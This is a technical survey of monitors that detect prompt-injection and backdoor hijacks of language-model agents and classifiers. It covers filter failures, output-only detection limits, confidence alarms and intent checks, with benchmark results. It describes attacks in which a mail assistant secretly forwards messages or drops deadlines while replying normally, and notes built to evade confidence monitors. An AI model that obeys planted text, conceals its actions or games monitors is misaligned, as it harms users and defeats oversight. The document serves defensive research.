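# Detecting task substitution when a hijacked model's output looks fluent and legitimate

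## How a model comes to do another task, and why ordinary checks pass it

A language-model application is a program that sends text to a language model and uses the output, for instance to answer questions, sort email or book travel. In task substitution, the model in such an application carries out a task that an attacker chose, instead of or alongside the user's task, while everything it writes stays coherent and inoffensive. The attacker can cause this by planting text where the model will read it or by tampering with the model's training.

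The user task is what the user asked for, and the injected task is what the attacker wants. A hijack is a run in which the model acts on the attacker's goal. A monitor is a program, often a second model, that decides whether a run is a hijack.

### One context, several authors

A language model receives a single stretch of text, called its context. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) usually come first, followed by the conversation so far, the user's latest request, and whatever the application has fetched, such as emails, web pages and files. Anything that neither the user nor the developer wrote is untrusted text. No firm boundary separates the developer's instructions from the rest, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes developers who join all this text into one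 prompt and treat the answer as if there were one. A database can hold a customer's entry apart from the command that stores it, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers train models to rank instructions by how far they should trust the source, and OpenAI reports that this training makes its models more robust to planted instructions. But this ranking is learned and can fail.

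Task substitution is riskier when the application is an agent, a model that works in steps by calling tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model emits a structured request, the application's code rather than the model runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to summarise the unread email and list any deadlines. The request enters the context together with a list of tools: read mail, mark as read, forward, and send. The model emits a tool call for the unread messages, and the application fetches them and appends their text, the tool output, to the context. The model then either requests another call or writes its final reply. A clean run needs one call and one reply. The record of these steps is the trace.

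*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes each step as a draw from the model, action ~ f( · | p, T, M). Here p is the user's prompt, T is the sequence of earlier actions and tool outputs, and M is the stored memory, which includes the system prompt. An attacker who can place a sentence in T can influence every later action.

Indirect prompt injection can work through an email. A user asks an assistant to go through their unread messages, and one of them, from a stranger, contains text meant for the assistant. The stranger only has to send the email and never touches the user's prompt or the application. When the assistant fetches the message as asked, the planted text enters the same context as the user's request. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, putting misleading instructions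 into the conversation.

A backdoor is planted much earlier, when someone with influence over a model's training teaches it a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The mail assistant might summarise faithfully for months and then drop every deadline from any inbox that contains the phrase. The phrase need not be an instruction, so scanning incoming mail for instructions can miss it. Some detectors look inside the model for the uniform shift that a trigger causes. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that does this.

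### Three outcomes in one inbox

Suppose the unread mail includes a contract that the user must return by Friday. A hijack of the mail assistant can then have one of three outcomes.

The injected task may replace the user's task. For example, an assistant asked to summarize an inbox instead forwards the messages to an outside address and politely reports that it has processed the inbox. The user gets no summary and may well notice.

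The other task may also run alongside the one the user requested. The assistant forwards the messages and then writes a complete, accurate summary with the Friday deadline at the top, so a user who sees only the reply has no reason to complain. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same request in its example scenario, where an extra tool call sends the retrieved emails to the attacker.

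The attacker may instead alter a decision inside the user's task, which is called task tampering. The assistant still takes only steps that belong to that task. It reads the mail and writes a summary without calling any unexpected tool, but the summary omits the contract or changes Friday to the following Friday.

A real case can fit more than one category. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which one scenario had the assistant mark a message with a critical deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary. The omission is tampering, but marking the message as read is an extra action that nobody requested. Across 41 scenarios and 13 models, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if code confirmed the harmful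 action and a judge model confirmed that the visible reply gave no sign of it. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are upper bounds for a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew the exact action to aim for. A clean-looking reply after a hijack was common but far from guaranteed. Once the harmful action had gone through, the reply also met the judge's criteria about 53% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24% for Claude Opus 4.5.

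Tampering is hard to define. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that must order ingredients and reads text on a recipe page telling it which saved payment method to use. They class this as a violation because only the user may choose how to pay, even though the purchase itself serves the request. Yet their combined formula for a secure action allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the user's objective. Taken literally, that condition allows the payment. A definition based on whether an action serves the task can therefore miss an attack whose goal fits within the task.

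### Why ordinary checks let all three through

Most operators already filter what their models read and write, usually with perplexity filters, harmful-content classifiers and format checks. These test whether text is odd, forbidden or malformed, so they don't catch a forwarded email or a missing deadline.

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)), so ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores high. A perplexity filter blocks text that scores above a threshold, which works against attack strings that an optimisation program has assembled from near-random tokens. Shi and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of benign emails, and on Gemini 1.5 Pro the filter caught 68.75% of these attacks. It caught none of the attacks from two other methods,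 which produce readable language. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) had already reported high miss rates for perplexity detection, over both whole texts and short windows.

Lowering the threshold does not make a perplexity filter effective. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured the perplexity of documents planted in the collections that question-answering systems search. On one dataset, the clean passages averaged 29.0 and varied widely, while the planted ones clustered around 12.2. On a set of financial texts, the planted documents were more fluent than the genuine ones. A filter for odd text missed all of them, and a filter for unusually smooth text would have penalised the most reliable legitimate passages. The hijacked model's own reply is even harder for a perplexity filter to catch, because the model generates it by choosing likely words.

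Harmful-content classifiers compare text with lists of forbidden categories, such as hate speech or instructions for self-harm, and forwarding an email is not on those lists. Shi and colleagues point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow injected instructions because they look legitimate to it. Abdelnabi and colleagues go further. They use "task drift" to mean any deviation from the user's task caused by external text, and they treat it as a security failure even when the injected instruction is harmless. In their view, the violation lies in where the instruction came from, which content categories don't capture.

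Shi and colleagues also tried changing the question. They prompted ShieldGemma, a content moderation model, to judge whether a response broke the rule of following only the user's instructions. It detected between 95.7% and 97.6% of attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it also flagged 31.1% of benign examples. They suspect that the false positives came from its moderation training and their use of spam emails as the benign set. The high detection rate is still encouraging, and it came from asking whose instructions the response followed instead of what it said.

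Format checks, the simplest kind, confirm that a tool call names a real tool, that its arguments have the right types, and that the reply has the expected structure. The forwarding call in the mail example has a valid address and a valid message number, so it passes. Stricter versions restrict which tools a task may use. This stops some replacements and additions, but tampered runs use only the expected tools. On a benchmark made only of such cases, *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) reports 15.4% attack success with a tool-policy check and 17.0% without any defence.

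David C warns that attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways to get past a filter that scans incoming mail for blocked phrases. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that input classifiers do not usually catch developed attacks that resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests. It compares catching these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

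That context includes the user's request. If the user had written "forward my unread mail to my accountant", the correct call could have been identical to the one that sends the mail to a stranger in the hijacked run. Siu and colleagues build their framework on this point. They treat security as a relation between an action and its circumstances, so the same action can appear in two runs and be a violation in only one. They add that filters that check only the output lack information about which inputs caused it.

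### What a monitor could look at instead

Ideally, a monitor would know which piece of text caused each action and who wrote that text. Siu and colleagues call identifying the text that caused an action "instruction attribution" and consider it an open problem in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. In practice, monitors rely on five kinds of evidence that are easier to obtain.

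Checking the output takes the least work, and it can reveal a clumsy replacement, such as a reply with no summary in it. Comparing each action with the user's request exposes the forwarding call, because a request for a summary gives no reason to forward anything. A masked re-run tests the cause more directly. The same model reads the same mail with the user's request removed or replaced, and if it makes the forwarding call again, something other than the request caused it. Another check is to give the same request to a second model, called a reference model, and compare the results. Its summary might include the Friday deadline that the first model's summary left out. A reference model also helps with backdoors, because re-running a backdoored model runs the backdoor again.

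The last kind is internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare them before and after the model reads external data. They see an advantage in not relying on the output, which could hide that the model received or executed an injected task. Classifiers on activations are called probes, and according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), Anthropic already runs them on tool outputs across many of its products.

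### Counting hits and misses

Comparing these signals requires a few standard measures. As an invented example, suppose a monitor checks 1,000 runs of the mail assistant, 250 of which contain planted text.

| Runs | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, attacker's goal reached (hijacks) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Attacked, goal not reached | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Not attacked | 30 | 720 | 750 |

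Recall is the share of hijacks that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean runs it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real hijacks, here 80 of 125, or 64%. It falls as hijacks become rarer, even if the monitor stays the same. The attack success rate describes the agent and is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reached the goal, here 100 of 250, or 40%. If the application blocked every flagged run, the attack success rate would drop to 20 of 250, or 8%.

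Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for an alert. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random hijacked run scores higher than a random clean run, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the monitor in the table gave only a yes or a no, the hijacked run would score higher in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of pairs and tie in 23%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.875.

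A detector can have a good AUROC and still be useless, because an operator has to run it at a single threshold, usually one that gives few false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-examined detectors that scan tool outputs for injections. At their default thresholds, they raised false alarms on a fifth of benign outputs, and one gave its maximum score to a routine confirmation that a password had been updated. When the thresholds were set to hold false alarms at 1%, the detectors missed almost every injected output.

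A monitor's recall also depends on what counts as a positive. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* counts any moment when the agent has just read injected text, whether or not the agent obeys it. By that rule, the monitor in the table has a recall of 95 in 250, or 38%, with no change in its behaviour. Figures for detecting planted text are therefore not interchangeable with those for detecting hijacks.

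Much of the research uses AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 user tasks across office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024). Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals originally gave 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings. Code decides whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the environment afterwards, for example to see whether money left an account. This avoids relying on a grading model, which planted text could sway.

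## What the output alone can reveal

The simplest monitor reads only the application's output, such as an assistant's final reply or a classifier's label. It doesn't need the user's request or the untrusted text, and it works on models whose internals are inaccessible. The more hijacked outputs differ from clean ones, the more it can catch, and a short calculation gives the upper limit.

### A ceiling on every output monitor

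Let P(y) be the probability that a hijacked run returns the output y, and Q(y) the probability that a clean run returns it. A monitor that sees only the output amounts to a list A of outputs that trigger an alert. Its recall is P(A), the chance that a hijacked output is on the list, and its false-positive rate is Q(A). So

recall − false-positive rate = P(A) − Q(A) = Σ (P(y) − Q(y)), summed over every y in A.

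An output adds to this sum if it is more common in hijacked runs and subtracts from it if it is more common in clean runs, so the best list contains exactly the outputs with P(y) > Q(y). The sum over that list is the total variation distance between P and Q, which also equals ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)| over all outputs. It is 0 if hijacked and clean runs return the same outputs equally often, and 1 if they never return the same output. No monitor that uses only the output, however capable, can have a gap between recall and false-positive rate larger than this distance.

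Suppose a program uses a language model to sort news articles into World, Sports, Business or Science. The four labels are equally common in clean runs, and an attacker always wants World. The total variation distance between the clean and hijacked label distributions is ½ (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75, which is the largest possible gap between a monitor's recall and its false-positive rate. A monitor that flags every World label reaches this limit, with 100% recall and 25% false positives, because it also flags every genuine World story. To hold false positives at 5%, it can flag only one World label in five, chosen at random because the label is its only input. It then catches 20% of hijacks, which is the most any monitor can catch from the label alone at that false-positive rate.

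An attacker who wants each label equally often is even harder to catch. Each label then makes up a quarter of both the hijacked and the clean outputs, so the distance between the two distributions is 0. A monitor that flags 5% of outputs will catch 5% of hijacks, no better than chance.

The bound applies to one output at a time. Over many outputs, the attacker who always wants World can be detected from the label totals. If attacks hit a random tenth of 1,000 articles, the expected share of World labels rises from 25% to 32.5%, while chance moves that share by only about 1.4 percentage points. An operator could infer an attack without knowing which labels were false. This works only if the real mix of news is stable, and it fails against the attacker who varies the label.

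Richer outputs can raise the limit on how much hijacking is detectable from the output alone. A program may also return the probability of each label, and a reply of several paragraphs can differ from a clean one in far more ways than a single word can. But the attacker influences P and can try to make hijacked outputs resemble clean ones.

Showing the monitor the request or the input can also raise the ceiling, and never lowers it, because the monitor can ignore the extra information. The comparison is then between pairs of input and output, so the monitor can distinguish requested forwarding from unrequested forwarding. In the news example, suppose that the monitor knows each article's true topic, that the classifier labels 96% of clean articles correctly, and that the attacker always picks a wrong label, varying it evenly. The label alone is then no help in detecting a hijack, but a monitor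 that flags every mismatch between label and topic catches every hijack with 4% false positives, a gap of 0.96.

The monitor has to identify the topic, but if it reads the article to do so, it also reads the attacker's text.

### Replies that hide the action

An agent's reply is free text, so it can reveal a hijack in many ways. In most scenarios of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack counted as a success only if the reply hid the harmful action.

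The judge model received a description of the scenario and the conversation without the planted text, then scored the reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. Concealment was always one of them, and some scenarios added others, such as whether the reply misled the user about what the agent had done. Every score had to be above 7, a threshold the organisers took from earlier competitions and did not tune on the new data. Thirty-four of the 41 scenarios used this test, and the other seven used code that checked for the harmful action.

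As the previous section reported, the reply met the judge's criteria for concealment in about 53% of completed hijacks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. The remaining 47% and 76% do not measure the recall of a monitor that reads replies. Participants saw each reply before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of about 272,000 attempts. They could hold back attempts with telltale replies, which would make concealment look more common than it is. However, the judge knew which scenario it was looking at, and an operator's monitor would not, which could make a monitor's recall look higher than it would be. A monitor also has to avoid flagging clean replies, which the competition did not require of the judge.

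The attackers' overall success rate also varied by type of agent, from 4.82% for agents that call tools such as mail or shopping services to 3.13% for agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard and 2.51% for coding agents. The organisers suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any additional filters, so the rates are for the models alone.

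A low success rate per attempt is only partly reassuring when attackers can keep trying. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant pace for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

Attackers could also reuse successful attacks. The organisers re-ran 2,679 of them on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of those from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models.

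### Newer models

Those models are now old. Gray Swan, the AI security company that runs the Arena, held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched the contest for AI agents in October with $300,000 in prizes. The first competition offered $40,000.

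Developers' own tests suggest that the best models now resist most planted instructions. In its system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic calls the model its most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures for its three GPT-5.6 models. Indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, while attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's robustness figure for the later GPT-6 Sol, which means just under 3% of indirect attacks succeeded. The two sets of figures may come from different tests, so a difference of less than one point is weak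 evidence of progress.

Reflection AI tested its own Beam model and ten other recent models against one fixed attack, using variants of two agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo. Without a defence prompt, the attack's success rate on the AgentDojo variant ranged from 0.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 43.4% for Inkling 1T, with Beam at 3.1%. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, which adapts its attacks, got further against Beam with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual injections rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still find one that worked in most scenarios.

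The comparison also suggests that completing the user's task is weak evidence that a model wasn't hijacked. The researchers graded the user's task and the attacker's goal separately. On the second benchmark, Inkling 1T carried out the attacker's goal in 45.4% of attacked runs and completed the user's task in 75.0%, only slightly below its 76.7% without attacks. The two shares total 120.4%, so the model must have done both in at least a fifth of the attacked runs. A monitor that checked only whether the model completed the user's task would have passed all of those runs. The grading did not cover whether the replies mentioned the extra action.

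### Alarms on a classifier's confidence

Classifiers allow a cleaner test of output monitoring because their whole output is a label and a few probabilities. A natural safeguard is to send the input to a human reviewer whenever the model's top probability falls below a cutoff. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard in November 2026 on three general language models and two decision models, which return only structured answers such as a choice among options. Backdoored models are a separate case because training, rather than a planted note, shapes their confidence.

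The main task was the news example, with articles from a standard dataset and four possible topics. For each article, the researchers picked the attacker's label at random from the three wrong ones. They counted a hijack when the model returned that label after giving a different answer to the clean article. This is close to the evenly varied case above, where a monitor can learn nothing from the label alone, so any hijacks the alarm catches are caught because of the probabilities.

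To set the alarm threshold, the researchers scored clean articles by one minus the model's top probability for each. With 100 clean articles and a 5% false-alarm target, the threshold is the 96th smallest score, so only the four least confident answers would raise an alarm. They then tested the alarm on other articles, using 100 articles to set the threshold and 200 to test it in the first run, and 500 and 400 in the second.

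With fifteen different planted texts and 200 articles, hijacked answers were usually less confident than clean ones, and the AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 on all five systems. But against a plain note naming the attacker's label, the alarm missed 54% to 73% of hijacks on the three language models in the smaller run and 36% to 54% in the larger one. Even with 10% false alarms allowed, it missed 22% to 45% of hijacks across the two runs.

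The researchers also tried a version of the note whose writer knew that the alarm read confidence. The writer did not need to know the threshold or to query any model. These are the results of the larger run:

| System | Hijacked by plain note | Missed by alarm | AUROC | Hijacked by alarm-aware note | Missed by alarm | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 65% | 36% | 0.90 | 100% | 95% | 0.74 |
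| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 54% | 0.92 | 100% | 100% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30% | 53% | 0.90 | 100% | 99% | 0.65 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 2 of 2 | – | 75% | 77% | 0.86 |
| Jev 1.14 | 10% | 68% | 0.91 | 16% | 59% | 0.92 |

On the three language models, the alarm-aware note made the attack more successful and harder to detect. On gpt-6-luna, the alarm caught 18 of 383 hijacks (4.7%) and flagged 5.5% of clean articles, so it did no better than flagging articles at random. On Kimi-K3, it caught none of 386 hijacks.

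The same thing happened when the task was to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. The alarm missed 98% to 100% of the hijacks caused by the alarm-aware note on the language models. For two of the three models, even the ranking was indistinguishable from chance.

### Why good ranking can go with poor blocking

AUROC weights every pairing of a hijacked run with a clean run equally. But if an alarm is limited to a 5% false-positive rate, the share of hijacks it catches depends only on how they compare with the most suspicious-looking 5% of clean runs.

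The monitor that flags World labels has the same AUROC, 0.875, as the invented mail monitor in the previous section. Every hijack carries the label World, while three quarters of clean articles do not. The remaining quarter tie with the hijacks, and each tie counts half. At 5% false positives, the World-label monitor catches only 20% of hijacks, compared with 80% for the mail monitor.

This problem is worse with confidence scores, because most clean answers have a top probability near 1. Suppose 92% of clean answers have a top probability of 0.99, the other 8% are hard cases at 0.60, and every hijacked answer is at 0.80. Each hijacked answer looks more suspicious than 92% of clean answers, so the AUROC is 0.92. But an alarm that flags answers at 0.80 must also flag the hard cases, since their confidence is even lower. That would be a false positive rate of 8%, so an alarm limited to 5% catches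 no hijacks.

The experiment showed the same pattern. In the smaller run, the cutoffs on the three language models fell between 0.62 and 0.72. In one example, gpt-6-luna classified a hijacked sports article as World with a probability of 0.73, which was low for a clean answer but still high enough to pass. Hijacks by the alarm-aware note had a median top probability of 0.96 to 0.99, far above any practical cutoff.

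A monitor could in principle flag outputs in a middle range of confidence instead of everything below a cutoff. In the invented case, that would catch every hijack with no false alarms. But the operator would have to know which range hijacks fall in, and the alarm-aware note shows how easily an attacker can change it.

The few hard cases also make the threshold unstable. Yao and colleagues kept the larger run's test articles fixed and repeatedly drew 100 of its clean articles to set the threshold for gpt-6-luna. In 95% of the draws, the alarm missed between 24% and 64% of the plain-note hijacks. An operator who tests such an alarm once, on a small sample, could get a result near either end of that range.

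Two concurrent studies that the researchers discuss found similar weaknesses. Hu and colleagues let a program act only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, and 13.8% of attacked requests still ended in a wrong automated action. Azizi and colleagues sent the least certain tenth of decisions to review, which lowered the average attack success rate only from 60% to 54%. Confidence may still help decide which inputs a reviewer sees first, but it is a weak way to block attacks, and when attacks are rare, most of its alerts will be false.

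### Asking again, or asking another model

If one answer reveals too little, a second might help, because a hijacked label may change when the model or the wording changes. Yao and colleagues tested both changes on the articles where the alarm-aware note had worked.

Neither consulting a second model nor rewording the question helped detect hijacks of the three language models. In every pairing of the three, the second model gave the same attacked article the attacker's label 99% to 100% of the time. When the same model received a reworded question with the options shuffled, it returned the attacker's label every time. An alarm that combined low confidence with disagreement between the two wordings missed all 191 hijacks on Kimi-K3 and all 193 on Qwen3.8-Flash. On gpt-6-luna, the two wordings already disagreed on 7% of clean articles, so no setting could meet the 5% target for false alarms.

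A checker that sees the input can potentially detect more, but in practice the input can also hijack the checker. Here, the model giving the second opinion read the planted note and followed it too.

A second reader that resists the note is more useful. Jev 1.14, one of the decision models, returned the attacker's label on only 10% to 12% of these articles. A combined alarm using Jev missed 22 of 192 hijacks on Kimi-K3 and 23 of 193 on Qwen3.8-Flash. It could not meet the false-alarm target on gpt-6-luna, again because the two systems disagreed too often on clean articles. Microsoft-Decision-1, which returned the attacker's label about three quarters of the time, was a poorer check. But when the researchers searched for a text that worked on Jev specifically, the one they found hijacked it on 78% of articles.

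### Defences that changed the prompt

The measures that helped most on the language models make hijacks less frequent without using the output, so a monitor has fewer to catch.

A brief warning that the article was untrusted reduced the plain note's success by 13 to 22 percentage points, but the alarm-aware note still succeeded on 99% to 100% of articles with the language models. On Microsoft-Decision-1, the same warning cut the alarm-aware note's success from 76% to zero, so an operator has to test the warning on the system in use.

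Explicit rules worked better. The researchers placed the article between an opening and a closing marker and told the model that everything between them was data to classify. The alarm-aware note's success fell from 100% to 2% on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, which received the rules as a system message. On gpt-6-luna, where the rules came after the question, the note's success fell only to 33%, but it fell to 3% when the researchers moved the same rules into a system message. Accuracy on clean articles changed by at most one percentage point.

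The placement of the rules mattered even more when the attacker knew the markers. One text written with the markers in mind hijacked gpt-6-luna on 89% of articles when the rules came after the question, but on only 4% when the same rules were in the system message. On Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each of three such texts succeeded on at most 3 of 95 articles. Three handwritten texts are a limited test, and the researchers compared placements on only one model.

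Agents show a similar effect. Reflection AI added a short policy to the developer's prompt, telling the agent to treat tool outputs as data and continue the user's task. On the AgentDojo variant, the success rate of its fixed attack fell from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T and from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. The share of user tasks completed fell by at most 5.2 percentage points across the 11 models. The attack text was the same with and without the policy, so these figures don't measure how well the policy works against an attacker who tailors the text to it.

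## Judging each action against the user's request

When a tool call looks the same in a clean run and a hijacked one, comparing it with the user's request can often distinguish the two. An intent check is a monitor that tests whether the request gives the agent a reason for the action. Most intent checks run after the agent proposes an action and before the application carries it out, so they can block the action as well as report it.

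In its simplest form, an intent check is a function of three things:

J(request, history, proposed action) → aligned or misaligned.

The history is the part of the run that the monitor is allowed to see, such as earlier actions and their tool outputs. Siu and colleagues define an ideal monitor, H(a, T, o), where a is the next action, T is the run so far and o is the objective expressed in the user's prompt. H returns 1 if the action contributes to the objective, a property they call action alignment, and 0 if it does not. Working monitors can only approximate H, usually by asking a language model.

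Siu and colleagues distinguish action alignment from task alignment, which concerns the run as a whole. In one of their examples, a cooking assistant asked to suggest recipes turns on the microphone to record nearby conversation. The recording might reveal useful ingredients, and the run is still about recipes, but the request doesn't authorise recording. In another, an assistant asked to order ingredients starts shopping for a skillet because the recipe recommends a particular pan. The run has drifted beyond the user's task, although nobody attacked it. An intent check should flag both cases, so an alert means that an action lacks a justification, not necessarily that the model was hijacked.

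### Three conditions for an aligned action

Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, give a fuller definition for computer-use agents, which work through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. An action is aligned if it meets three conditions:

1. It serves the user's instruction and is not a response to some other directive, such as planted text.
2. It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
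3. It is a reasonable step, direct or indirect, towards completing the user's task.

An action can be aligned even if it is inefficient or fails. An agent that opens the wrong menu while looking for a setting is still trying to do what the user asked.

Each condition requires different evidence. A judge can assess whether an action is a reasonable step by comparing it with the request. It has to predict the consequences, because the action hasn't run yet. Whether the action serves the user's instruction or someone else's depends on what caused it, which neither the request nor the action shows directly. The judge therefore infers the cause from how well the action fits the request and from any suspicious instructions it can see. This works when the injected task is very different from the user's task, but less well as the two become more similar.

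### Scoring each instruction

Task Shield, which Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, built for tool-calling agents, breaks the judgement into three steps.

First, a language model extracts the instructions from every message. Those in the user's messages become the list of user tasks. The model also rewrites questions as instructions and looks for instructions nested inside other text, because any instruction it misses won't be checked.

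Next, the model scores each instruction or tool call e that comes from the agent or a tool output against each user task t. The score s(e, t) is 1 for a direct contribution, 0 for none, and in between for a useful intermediate step. Task Shield adds up the scores,

S(e) = Σ s(e, t), summed over all user tasks t,

and flags e only if S(e) = 0. In one example, the user asks how many appointments they have on a certain day and wants a summary of each. The agent's calendar lookup scores 0.9. An instruction in the calendar data to email a stranger scores 0.

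Finally, Task Shield returns feedback that identifies the flagged instruction, warns that it may lead the agent away from the user's goals, and restates the user's tasks. It blocks a flagged tool call and lets the agent try again. If the flagged instruction is in a tool output, the agent receives the output together with the warning.

Jia and colleagues chose graded scores because strict yes-or-no answers were unstable and sometimes blocked legitimate preparatory steps. But the resulting rule is lenient, because an action passes with even a small score for any one user task. A longer request therefore gives an unrelated action more chances to pass.

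On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, the strongest of three existing attacks succeeded in 47.69% of cases without a defence and in 2.07% with Task Shield. With Task Shield, the agent also completed more user tasks under attack, 69.79% compared with 50.08%. Attacks still succeeded most often in banking, at 6.25%. The researchers ran each case once and did not test attacks tailored to Task Shield.

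They also tested the two checks separately, using GPT-4o-mini on the Slack messaging tasks:

| What Task Shield checked | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | Median time per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.14% | 48.57% | 6 s |
| The agent's tool calls | 7.62% | 52.38% | 39 s |
| Tool outputs | 4.76% | 63.80% | 19 s |
| Both | 0.95% | 50.48% | 63 s |

Checking tool outputs was faster and left the agent more useful, probably because it dealt with the planted text before the agent began to follow it. But that check searches for instructions that don't belong, so only the check on tool calls is strictly an intent check. The tool-call check can stop an unjustified action even if the extraction step missed the text that caused it.

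### Following the run, or comparing the tasks

AlignmentCheck, which Meta released in 2025 as part of its LlamaFirewall toolkit, makes one broad check instead of scoring many instructions. A language model reads the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then judges whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. In the mail example, AlignmentCheck should accept the call that reads the messages and flag the one that forwards them.

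Reading the actions in sequence also helps reveal gradual drift. Ten searches on an unrelated subject are harder to excuse than a single extra one. Ning and colleagues note that some failures become visible only after many low-risk steps, and leave explicit modelling of such drift to future work.

*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) compares tasks and does not look at actions. It starts from the observation that attackers can reword an injection endlessly but must always add a task that the application's owner did not authorise. A model first summarises the system prompt and the incoming text as tasks of two to five words, such as "manage calendar" or "send email". It then labels each pairing of a developer's task with an incoming task as related or unrelated. Finally, it groups the related tasks and raises an alarm if an incoming task is left over.

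The paper gives two versions of the alarm rule. In the algorithm, a task is suspicious if it is unrelated to every other task, whereas the prompt has the model raise an alarm if any two tasks are unrelated. Suppose an assistant's system prompt covers email and calendars. A request to send an email would pass under the algorithm's rule but could trigger an alarm under the prompt's, because sending email is unrelated to managing a calendar.

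With GPT-5-mini as the judge, PromptSleuth missed 3.4% of the injections in AgentDojo and flagged 2.4% of clean inputs. On PromptSleuth's own benchmark, both error rates were below 0.1%. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini also missed fewer than 0.1% of injections on that benchmark, but it flagged 14.5% of clean inputs because it mistook task-like passages in the data for instructions. These figures measure detection of planted text, so they aren't comparable with Task Shield's attack success rates.

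PromptSleuth also uses a looser standard of comparison than the user's request. If the system prompt allows the assistant to manage email, forwarding messages to a stranger would probably pass because it is a related task. If the user had only asked for a summary, a judge that compared the forwarding with that request would have reason to flag it.

### How well judges do on single actions

An overcautious judge can achieve a low attack success rate, so that rate doesn't show how often a judge is right. Ning and colleagues therefore built MisActBench, a set of 2,264 labelled actions from 558 runs of computer-use agents. Three annotators labelled each action and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). They found 1,000 misaligned actions, of which 562 followed malicious instructions, 210 caused harm by mistake and 228 were merely irrelevant.

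The researchers took the attacked runs from four existing benchmarks and kept only the successful attacks. Harmful mistakes are rare in normal use, so they created most of them by inserting a plausible mistake into a clean run. In one case, the user wants the subtitles removed from a video and saved as a separate file. The agent does this, then deletes the original video as if tidying up.

Their own detector, DeAction, has two stages. First, a model quickly checks whether the action is obviously a step in the user's task. If it is, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a slower analysis looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the click or keystroke would do, predicts the result and compares it with the user's objective. If the action fails this analysis, the agent receives the analysis and proposes another action.

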